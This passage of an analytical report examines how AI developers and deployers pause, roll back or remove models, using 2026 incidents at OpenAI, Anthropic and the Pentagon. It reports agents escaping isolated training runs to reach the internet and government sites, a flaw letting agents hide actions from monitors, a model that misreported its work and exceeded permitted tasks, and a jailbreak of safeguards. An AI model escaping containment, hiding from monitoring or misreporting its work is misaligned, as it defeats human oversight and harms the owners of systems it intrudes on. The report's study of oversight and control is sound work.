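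- **Training for release.** For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, for its latest models intended for deployment.
- **The largest planned training run.** OpenAI restarted this run on 28 August, after it had put new security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs in September.

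Smaller-scale training continued, as did work on products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI also changed how it stops suspicious activity. If its automated monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This makes the decision easier, because staff don't have to prove that something is wrong before they stop it.

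### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training run that should have been offline found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and later decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Inference means running a trained model. Micah Carroll, a preparedness lead at OpenAI, described a wider halt, writing that "all inference" for these models had stopped. The difference matters to staff, who could still ask a model questions if only tool use were banned.

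OpenAI set two conditions for restarting: confirming that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions, and doing more red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to find weaknesses. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed the pause on 25 September, so it lasted between six and eleven days. Internal use of the models resumed on the same day as training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

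OpenAI restarted training with limits. It barred internet access while training its most advanced models, and said it would not put the model from the September incident back into training. It also expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic reported on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes two halts that followed. The company paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused internal ones. For several weeks, it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

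By the end of August, the external evaluations and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments still needed a manual review, and others needed better software for detecting escape attempts. Anthropic asked outside testers to commit to new practices, such as monitoring the model in real time and checking before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed.

These halts were narrower than OpenAI's September pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said two weeks before the post that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

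### What the halts required of staff

The table sets out what each halt required, including the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, an OpenAI model planned for October. The column on confirming the stop is partly inference, because the posts of 18 and 31 August explain how the companies decided what could restart but not how they made sure everything had stopped.

| Halt | Detect the problem | Judge that something fell short | Stop the work | Confirm the stop | Set conditions for restarting |
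|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Trace an attack to its own agents | Decide that isolation and monitoring were too weak | Halt research with tools and training for release | Account for every research workload | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Recognise that an offline agent had reached the internet | Decide that other runs might have the same gap | End one run by hand, then halt the others | Account for every run and internal use | Gap closed, more red-teaming |
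| GPT-6.1 Astra | Notice in tests that the model misreported its work | Decide that it was not reliable enough to release | Cancel the release | Keep it out of customer products | Find out why reliability had declined |
| Anthropic, July and August | Find unauthorised access in past tests | Decide which environments were high-risk | Suspend tests and risky training | Check outside testers as well as its own staff | New monitoring, testers' commitments, manual review |

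All of this is oversight and shutdown competence. The work is specialised, and it needs enough people as well as skilled ones. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide what to do with each one that the automated checks flagged. In April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments, and it reinstated them only after repairs.

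Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags from the automated check as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. More reviewers would therefore not have solved the whole problem.

The hardest part of a pause may be confirming that the agents have stopped. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. If agents can hide their actions, an empty monitoring log doesn't prove that they have stopped. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

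### What the delays reveal about detection

Some developers noticed problems much faster than others. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September, according to Mediafax's Romanian news report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed any individual's personal data.

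The first delay was in detecting the incident. OpenAI found it while reviewing past activity, and acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover all training and inference with tools. The second delay was in disclosure, after OpenAI already knew what had happened. It may have needed some of that month to investigate, as it was reviewing many other incidents and has now notified more than 100 organisations. But the Australian authorities had not noticed the intrusion themselves, so they could not respond until OpenAI told them.

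In September, detection was much faster. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent about 15 minutes after it reached the chatbot, and a human reviewer began reviewing the case three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. The automatic stop had failed, so staff had to end the run by hand.

Chin and colleagues divide control into sensing, deciding and intervening. In this incident, sensing took minutes, and almost all of the delay came after a person had started to review the case. If the alert was in the highest-priority class, the staff took about five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's rule allows. If it was in a lower class, the monitoring probably rated the incident too low.

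A misunderstanding may also have slowed the decision. OpenAI found that when an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, some alerts were misread as a sign that it had not reached the internet, although its requests had already gone out. It is unclear from the available accounts whether this happened on 20 September.

The 15-minute figure shouldn't be taken as OpenAI's usual detection time. OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by a similar route, and its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of them. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, also discovered details of OpenAI agents' activity on US government websites that OpenAI had missed, and told the company about them, according to Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.

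Anthropic's investigation also had an outside trigger. It looked into its own tests in July because OpenAI had disclosed an escape. Until then, it had generally checked only a sample of evaluation records, after the tests ended. A developer can't pause over a problem it hasn't found, so the timing of these halts depended partly on what others published.

### Judging a model before release

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by stopping a model before it reaches customers, but only if their tests reveal the problem. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tests showed the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

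The judgement wasn't simple, because the model had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less likely to leave a difficult task unfinished. Such persistence is hard to separate from a tendency to push past limits. Staff had to decide how much unauthorised behaviour was too much in a model that customers might otherwise find more useful.

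Tests have also missed serious problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post of 20 July, describes how the company had earlier paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. Anthropic likewise acknowledged that its auditing before release had not warned it of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what developers intended) as severe as that seen in its security tests. In both cases, people discovered the problem only by using the model.

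In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agrees with OpenAI's decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. Companies can also change their own rules. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If an outside regulator made the decision instead, it would still need staff who can interpret the same test results.

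### What customers have to do

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers needed almost no manual skill, because they had never handed any work over to the model. Companies using the earlier GPT-6 Astra could keep using it. At most, they had to change their plans, for example by keeping staff on tasks they had hoped to hand over in October.

The decision may also have preserved a little human practice. OpenAI designed the new model to handle more complex tasks with less help from people, so customers who stayed with the earlier one would presumably go on giving that help. This is an inference from the new model's purpose, and nobody has measured the effect. The next section covers the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which raises different problems because that model was already in use.

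### What the developer's own staff have to do

A halt on internal tool use affects people's work much more directly. If OpenAI's researchers had been using its most capable models to write code, run experiments or search through data, in September they had to do that work themselves, put it off, or switch to a weaker model, which is in practice a rollback.

Anthropic stated in its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. If Claude writes 80 of every 100 lines, people would have to write five times as much to produce the same amount of code without it.

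That calculation probably overstates the extra work. Some of the code might not be worth writing by hand, and engineers would have more time to write their own if they no longer had to check Claude's. The figure also comes from Anthropic, which sells the model, and a share of lines doesn't show how much of the difficult thinking Claude did. Anthropic's summer halts covered testing and training, so they didn't show how well its engineers could code without Claude.

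OpenAI's September pause came closer to such a test, but it was too short to reveal much about skill. Researchers can postpone a hard programming task for a week, as they can during a service outage. To learn more, OpenAI would need to record which tasks its staff completed unaided, which they gave to weaker models and which they left until October. It could then compare the quality of the unaided work with similar work done before the pause.

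### Whether a pause gives people time to rebuild skills

The main objection to relying on pauses is that they do not reduce existing dependence on AI. A customer who could not work without AI before GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved still could not afterwards. Dependence can even grow during a pause, because customers may keep delegating more work to the same AI. A developer could therefore pause repeatedly without making it any easier for a hospital or a software firm to remove the models it already has.

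There is a reasonable argument for a long pause with a training plan. If developers stopped releasing stronger models for a year, people could practise working unaided and learn the faults of their current tools before stronger ones replaced them. The 2026 halts, however, lasted from several days to several weeks, and customers had no particular reason to practise during them.

The developers used the time mainly to repair their systems. OpenAI strengthened isolation and extended its monitoring, and Anthropic did much the same. In their August and September posts, neither company mentions giving staff practice working without AI.

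Anthropic came closest to rebuilding human capacity in the spring, before the July incidents. During the April freeze, it asked the people responsible for training environments to test and fix them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work. This gave more people experience of securing AI systems, but the aim was to improve the systems. The company did not report testing what its engineers could do unaided.

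OpenAI is delegating more security work to AI models and expects them to do most of it soon, including defending against other models. After the September incident, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, which is a good reason to use them. But if OpenAI has to halt those agents during a future incident, it will need people who can test the defences, or an older model it trusts to do so.

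A developer could make human skill one of its conditions for restarting. For example, OpenAI could stage a harmless escape without warning the staff on call, and restart training only once they had stopped the escape within 30 minutes. A hospital that pauses its order for a mammogram tool could wait until its radiologists had passed a test of reading old scans without AI.

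## Rolling back: returns to earlier or weaker models

A rollback should be easier for people than working without AI, because they still have an older tool. The recent cases mostly fit this, but in all of them people had used the newer version for only a few days.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government applied export controls to both models, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts. The order barred foreign nationals anywhere from accessing them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

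The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other software use a model. The greeting first failed at 9:59 pm, just over four and a half hours after the order. In the error message, Anthropic told him to use Opus 4.8, its next most capable model.

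The effect on customers depended on how they used Fable 5. New sessions opened on Opus 4.8 or on the user's default model. Sessions already running on Fable 5 failed, as did requests from software that called it by name, until customers changed their integrations. Companies that offered Fable 5 to their own customers had to cut it off too. Vercel told its users in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when access would return. Anthropic restored the model on its own products on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the suspension.

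Few rollbacks will have a better fallback than Opus 4.8. It had come out on 28 May, 12 days before Fable 5, so customers had used it recently. Anthropic was already using it to answer requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The older model was therefore still running, and nobody had to find, test or relearn it in a hurry.

### What three days of use can show

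A company can build a model into its software in three days, but its staff are very unlikely to forget how to do their jobs in that time. The failed requests are therefore evidence of technical dependence, because they show that some customers had written the model's name into their systems without setting up a fallback.

The suspension is much weaker evidence about human skill. A programmer who had Fable 5 write code on 11 June could have Opus 4.8 write it on 13 June, so the rollback barely tested whether she could write it herself. She lost only what Fable 5 could do and Opus 4.8 could not. The difference may have mattered most for long tasks, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Fable 5 as built for demanding reasoning and long agentic work. People who adopt a model in its first three days are also probably better than most at switching models.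 Moving people back after months of use, as in the experiment proposed earlier, would test skill better.

Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* concludes that lawyers should not rely on a single tool or model for anything critical. That is sensible, but a second model helps only if the same order doesn't cover it, and this order covered two models. Having a second model also doesn't help a law firm's staff stay able to work without AI.

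### An older model with the same hazard

The government acted after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. In response to their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. So Anthropic moved its customers to a model, Opus 4.8, that could also do what had prompted the order.

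Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching this conclusion, and its tests covered only the vulnerabilities in one report. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. If someone had found a way to make Fable 5 use those abilities, a return to Opus 4.8 would have removed a real hazard. A rollback makes people safer only if the danger comes from something the older model can't do, so someone has to test the older model for the specific problem first. O'Brien and colleagues' warning about earlier versions also implies this.

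Anthropic eventually chose a narrower remedy. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead, which amounts to a rollback for that request alone. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, so some programmers now get answers from two models in one session. The notice helps them because they may need to check the weaker model's code more closely.

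### OpenAI's two returns to GPT-4o

OpenAI reversed an update for a different reason in April 2025. The new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and started restoring the previous version three days later, which took about 24 hours. In the meantime, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery.

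Users didn't have to do anything. The difficult part was the judgement OpenAI's staff had made before the release. The standard tests looked good and users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results and user feedback, and later acknowledged that this was the wrong decision. Its staff had the technical skill to go back quickly, but without a test for the fault, they could not tell how seriously to take the testers' concerns.

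The second return came that August, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained, some because they missed the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI responded by letting paying users switch back. Everyone else stayed on GPT-5. The return may have made flattery more common, since OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as less prone to it than GPT-4o. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

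### Undoing an update and going back a generation

The April reversal undid a recent change to one model, while the other two cases moved people between different models. The table compares them from the user's side.

| Case | Model people went back to | Time with the newer version | What users had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The previous version of GPT-4o | About three days | Nothing |
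| GPT-4o, August 2025 | A model from the previous generation, as an option | A few days | Choose the older model |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | A less capable model, 12 days older | Three days | Change any software that called Fable 5 |

Undoing an update within days is usually easier than going back a generation after a year or two. In the first few days, people still remember how the old version behaved, and few have changed how they work to suit the new one. After a year or two, staff may have given the newer model tasks that the older one can't do, and new colleagues may never have used the older one.

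None of the three cases tests that situation. Even the return to Opus 4.8 took away Anthropic's most capable public model before customers had time to reorganise their work around that model. The ease of these rollbacks therefore isn't a good guide to how a hospital would manage if it went back to a haemorrhage tool from two years ago.

### How Knight Capital made its losses worse

Undoing even a recent update can be dangerous. Knight Capital, the trading firm mentioned earlier, increased its losses in 2012 by going back to old code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained how in its October 2013 order against the firm. The code was ordinary software, but a team replacing an AI model could make the same mistake.

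Knight sent customers' orders to the market through a router that ran on eight servers. The router still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. In July 2012, staff installed new code to replace Power Peg, and this code reused a flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

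On 1 August, orders carrying the flag began to arrive. Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg. The function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counting to another part of the code in 2005 and never retested Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders were complete.

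Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but not what it was. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers went back to the old code while flagged orders kept arriving, so Power Peg started on them too. The firm lost over $460 million on trades it made in about 45 minutes, slightly more than the $440 million in early reports.

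The old code was safe only with the old orders, though rolling back was a natural thing to try because the trouble had begun on the first day the new code was in use. Knight's staff needed to work out that one server differed from the other seven and foresee what the old code would do with the new flag. Until they knew this, stopping the whole router would have been safer.

Both abilities are part of shutdown competence. Procedures might have helped Knight, though better traders would not have. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate written guidance for such an incident. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in.

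The equivalent mistake with AI would be to restore an old model without changing anything around it. Suppose the hospital lets the newest version of its haemorrhage tool order follow-up scans automatically. If staff then restore last year's version and forget to withdraw that permission, a model that nobody tested for the task will order scans.

### Whether the older model still exists

A rollback requires an older model that still runs, software that works with it, knowledge of its faults, and people who can do the tasks it can't. Whether the older model still runs is largely up to the developer.

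In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises that, for at least as long as the company exists, it will keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it has publicly released. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi relays the criticism that the weights could be lost if Anthropic closed, and suggests that the company commit to having others take them over.

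However, a model can become unavailable even if its weights are kept. Anthropic still retires old models because the cost of running them for the public grows roughly in line with the number it offers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* distinguishes a deprecated model, which still works but has a retirement date, from a retired one, which no longer answers requests. Only Anthropic could bring a retired model back.

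Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It also publishes the earliest date on which it might do so, typically about a year after release. For Opus 4.8, that date is 28 May 2027. Some models last longer, but Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 19 February 2026, exactly a year after the date in its version number.

A deployer that has used a new model for more than a year may therefore find that the previous one is no longer available. Its staff will also have had more than a year to lose the skills that the older model requires, which could make going back hard even if the model were still available.

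Platforms that offer other companies' models set their own dates for retiring them, sometimes at shorter notice. During the Fable 5 suspension, GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)* (2026) gave users of its coding assistant Copilot 11 days to stop using that model. At the end of July, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot would drop Claude Sonnet 4.6 for everyone except individual subscribers on annual plans. Whether a user can roll back to an earlier model can therefore depend on their subscription.

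Anthropic also retired two older models, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, on 15 June, three days into the suspension of its newest model. The automation platform Make warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automatic process still using either model would fail. A customer who had kept Opus 4 as an emergency backup would have lost it within days of losing Fable 5.

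A deployer that wants to be able to return to an earlier model could negotiate a longer period in its contract. It could also keep its own copy of an open model, if it has the computers and staff to run it.

### Prompts, software and settings

An earlier model may still be available but not work with the software around it. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists four changes that can break programs written for Opus 5, the model before it. For instance, a program can no longer force Opus 5.5 to use a particular tool. These changes cause problems for customers who upgrade, but a team that has rewritten its programs for Opus 5.5 may also have to undo some of that work to return to Opus 5.

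Some differences cause no error. By default, text that Opus 5.5 writes between tool calls comes back empty. An application that shows users this text as a progress report could go blank even though every request succeeds. A team that checks only for error messages would miss this, so it needs to test the whole application with any model it plans to use. Anthropic advises customers to test newer models well before it retires an old one, and a deployer that wants a rollback option should run the same tests on an older model.

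Settings can also undo a rollback. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, changes some saved choices of Fable 5 to the general name "fable", which usually selects the newer Fable 5.1. Users who want the older version then have to select it by its exact name. Anthropic's *Set a default model for your organization* explains that administrators can choose which model each group of staff starts on. Someone who belongs to two groups with different defaults starts on the more capable model, or on the newer one if both are of the same type.

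Suppose a company moves its billing staff back to an older model after finding a fault in the new one. Anyone in billing who also belongs to the research group may still start each day on the faulty model. The administrator has to notice the overlap or block the faulty model for everyone in billing.

Finding every use of a model is easier if the developer keeps records. Anthropic's customers can download a file showing their API use by model and by key, the credential that each program uses to connect. An administrator can use this file to see which programs call the faulty model. It doesn't show which reports or decisions depend on those programs, so someone still has to ask the people who use the programs.

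### People who can do what the weaker model can't

Once the older model is running, people have to make up the difference between it and the newer one. How much skill that takes depends on what the newer model could do. If the newer model was only faster, staff need more time, but extra time won't help if it did work that few people can do.

Mythos 5 is an extreme case. Anthropic claims that it finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than "all but the most skilled human security experts". If so, a company that depended on Mythos 5 to find flaws and had to go back to a weaker model could replace the lost work only by hiring some of those experts. It would need only a few, but they would have to be more skilled than most of its work required before AI.

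A rollback is an exception to the idea that a smaller reversal needs less skill. It leaves most tasks with the AI and returns the hardest ones to people, whereas a full withdrawal returns the easy ones too. A rollback therefore needs fewer people, but the tasks they do by hand are harder on average. They also get little practice on easier cases, because the older model still handles those and, as the delegation models suggested, they have little reason to take them back.

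### Whether a weaker model is easier to oversee

People may check a weaker model's output more carefully, as the recruiter experiment suggests, but they also have more mistakes to find. Which effect is larger depends on how many more mistakes the weaker model makes and how many more of them people catch by checking carefully.

Suppose the newer model gets a share e of its answers wrong and staff catch a share c of those errors. The share of all answers that are wrong and get past the staff is e(1 − c). If the older model's error rate is e′, staff have to catch at least this share of its errors to do as well as before:

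c′ = 1 − (e/e′)(1 − c)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the newer haemorrhage tool is wrong on 2% of scans and radiologists catch half of its errors, leaving uncaught errors on 1% of scans. To match that result with the older version, they would have to catch 75% of its errors if it is wrong on 4% of scans, or 87.5% if it is wrong on 8%.

If greater alertness raises the share of errors radiologists catch from 50% to 80%, patients are better off with the older version only if it is wrong on fewer than 5% of scans. But radiologists who are more suspicious will also overrule the tool in some cases where it was right.

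The type of error matters as well as the number. An older model may make cruder mistakes, such as flagging the edge of the skull as a bleed, which a radiologist can dismiss at a glance, while a newer model's mistakes may be plausible enough to fool an expert. Staff might therefore catch a much larger share of the older model's errors without being any more alert.

A rollback can also take away some of the help a newer model gives people in checking its work. According to claudefa.st's *Claude Opus 4.8 Pricing, Benchmarks, and Is It Free*, a third-party guide, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. If Opus 4.8 failed to mention 5 of every 100 flaws, Opus 4.7 would fail to mention about 20. A programmer who went back to Opus 4.7 would then have to find about 15 more flaws without a warning, even if both models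 wrote equally good code.

Programmers who had come to treat the absence of a warning as a sign that the code was sound would be least able to notice a rollback. They might become more alert only after some flaws had got through. Telling them about the rollback would help, but they would still need to be able to find the flaws themselves.

A small step back may make oversight easier, especially if the older model's errors are obvious and staff know which model they are using. After a large step back, the number of errors probably outweighs any gain in staff alertness. Manual work then stays mostly the same, but staff need to be better at oversight than they did before the rollback.

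## Removing AI from selected functions: the Pentagon and the cockpit

Selective removal is meant to return chosen tasks to people while AI keeps doing the rest. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, ordered its staff to remove Claude from every military system. Most of the work appears to have gone to other AI models, so the order is a poor test of whether people can take work back. An Australian bank's reversal of job cuts and two airline accidents are better evidence of what people need when part of the automation stops.

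### The order to remove Claude

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and set a six-month deadline for phasing out its products.

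CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo on 6 March giving commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's AI. The deadline was therefore 2 September. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Claude on defence work.

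Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for a mission-critical activity with "no viable alternative". Units requesting one also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Users with the most critical work could therefore keep the model longest. The approved lists that O'Brien and colleagues proposed for emergencies would work in a similar way.

The military used Claude mainly to sift through intelligence reports, summarise them and pick out patterns. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take days of analysis. If people had taken over all of that work again, the military would have needed many more analysts or would have had to examine far fewer targets.

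### Finding every use of the model

Commanders could not remove Claude until they knew where it was being used. Shortly before the ban, the department didn't know how much its people used the model and was asking its commands to describe their use, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). Anthropic couldn't have supplied this information because it couldn't directly see how the department used Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered several times to help with the removal.

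Unnamed sources told Defense One that operators would also have to reconfigure the data they fed into the models and find new ways to share data with the intelligence agencies, which used Claude too. The sources said operators would then have to check that each replacement worked as the military expected.

The hardest case was probably Maven Smart System, an intelligence analysis and targeting platform from the software company Palantir. Its builders had used Claude Code to create many of its prompts and workflows, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. One source expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

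All of this is shutdown competence, especially the ability to foresee what depends on a system. The department seems to have acquired much of it during the dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described a "whoa moment" when the department's leaders realised they might depend on one supplier without an alternative. An annual exercise in working without Claude would have revealed this earlier.

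### Forecasts of the disruption

Officials and contractors disagreed about how hard the change would be. In February a senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). After the ban, Michael told a defence conference that he expected minimal disruption, MeriTalk reported. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, was more cautious than Michael in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

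| Who made the forecast | Forecast | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed sources, in Defense One | Three months or longer | Getting an equally powerful tool onto classified networks |
| The same sources | Twelve months or longer | Replacing the whole capability |
| Emil Michael | Minimal disruption | Users' switch to rival models with similar workflows |
| Cameron Stanley | More than a month | Only starting to move operations in Iran to other products |
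| Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security | 12 to 18 months | Certifying a new system in place of an existing one |

The forecasts mostly concern different parts of the job, so several of them could be right. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that a source close to Palantir said swapping one model for another was simple. The work around the model was slow because staff had to detach each integration separately and every replacement needed security approval.

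Michael's optimism was based on having other models ready, and Saunders was estimating how many months certification would take. None of the forecasts covered how long analysts would need to relearn to work without AI. The people planning the change evidently expected AI to keep doing the work.

### Users who kept Claude or went back to spreadsheets

Reuters quoted a Pentagon technologist who said that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows. Developers would also lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping for a settlement before the deadline.

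The military users' reluctance to give up Claude doesn't show that they had lost skills, and the same is true of the software developers who declined to work without AI. The military users thought Claude was better than the alternatives, and some expected to get it back. One contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

Officials and contractors also had to decide whether to commit to another supplier or remove Claude in a way that would let them return to it quickly. That choice affects training, because staff who expect a tool back in three months have little reason to practise working without it.

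The clearest example of people taking work back from AI comes from one official, who said that staff had used Claude to query large datasets and in some cases now did this manually with tools such as Microsoft Excel. The official called the change wasteful but did not call it impossible.

Staff had returned only to ordinary software, the middle step that CISA calls traditional automation. A computer still sorted and filtered the data, but the analyst had to decide which columns mattered and notice when a filter had dropped half the records. Reuters does not report how many queries staff handled this way, how long each took or how many mistakes staff made.

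### The end of the migration

On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other AI suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that all of the work on Maven had moved months earlier, and he expected the rest to move by the end of the month.

On 5 October the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Several people familiar with the matter, including former officials and contractors, had told the BBC that staff were still using Claude the week before for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. MyJoyOnline republished the BBC's report as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

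Michael had declared Claude's removal from Maven complete, but several of the BBC's sources described Claude as part of Maven. The sources may have been describing an earlier arrangement, or Michael may have meant only Palantir's main version. Davies could also have granted exemptions, though the BBC could not establish why use had continued past the deadline.

If the department's October statement is accurate, the removal took just over seven months from Hegseth's announcement. That is about a month longer than the memo allowed but much shorter than Saunders's estimate for a single system. Nobody has published figures on the speed or accuracy of the analysts' work before and after the removal, so the timing alone doesn't show that the disruption was minimal.

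The department has not resumed using Claude for military operations. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that it did not use Claude for "war activities" or supply chain activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on a political website. His answer was narrower than the October statement and did not rule out other uses. In May he had called Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities, a separate matter for the whole government.

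The legal dispute continues. In August, the district court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law, so the department can keep excluding Claude (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

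### How much work went to people

No published account gives the share of Claude's work that people took over, but the available evidence suggests it was small. Michael's 90% refers to work that moved to rival AI suppliers, and the only source for the manual queries in Excel is one official, who said they happened in "some cases".

The department was also encouraging its staff to use more AI. In July its instructors taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents. One official told Vincent that he would not look at any product his team hadn't run through AI at least once. The case is therefore mainly a change of supplier, and it tested very little how well staff could work without AI.

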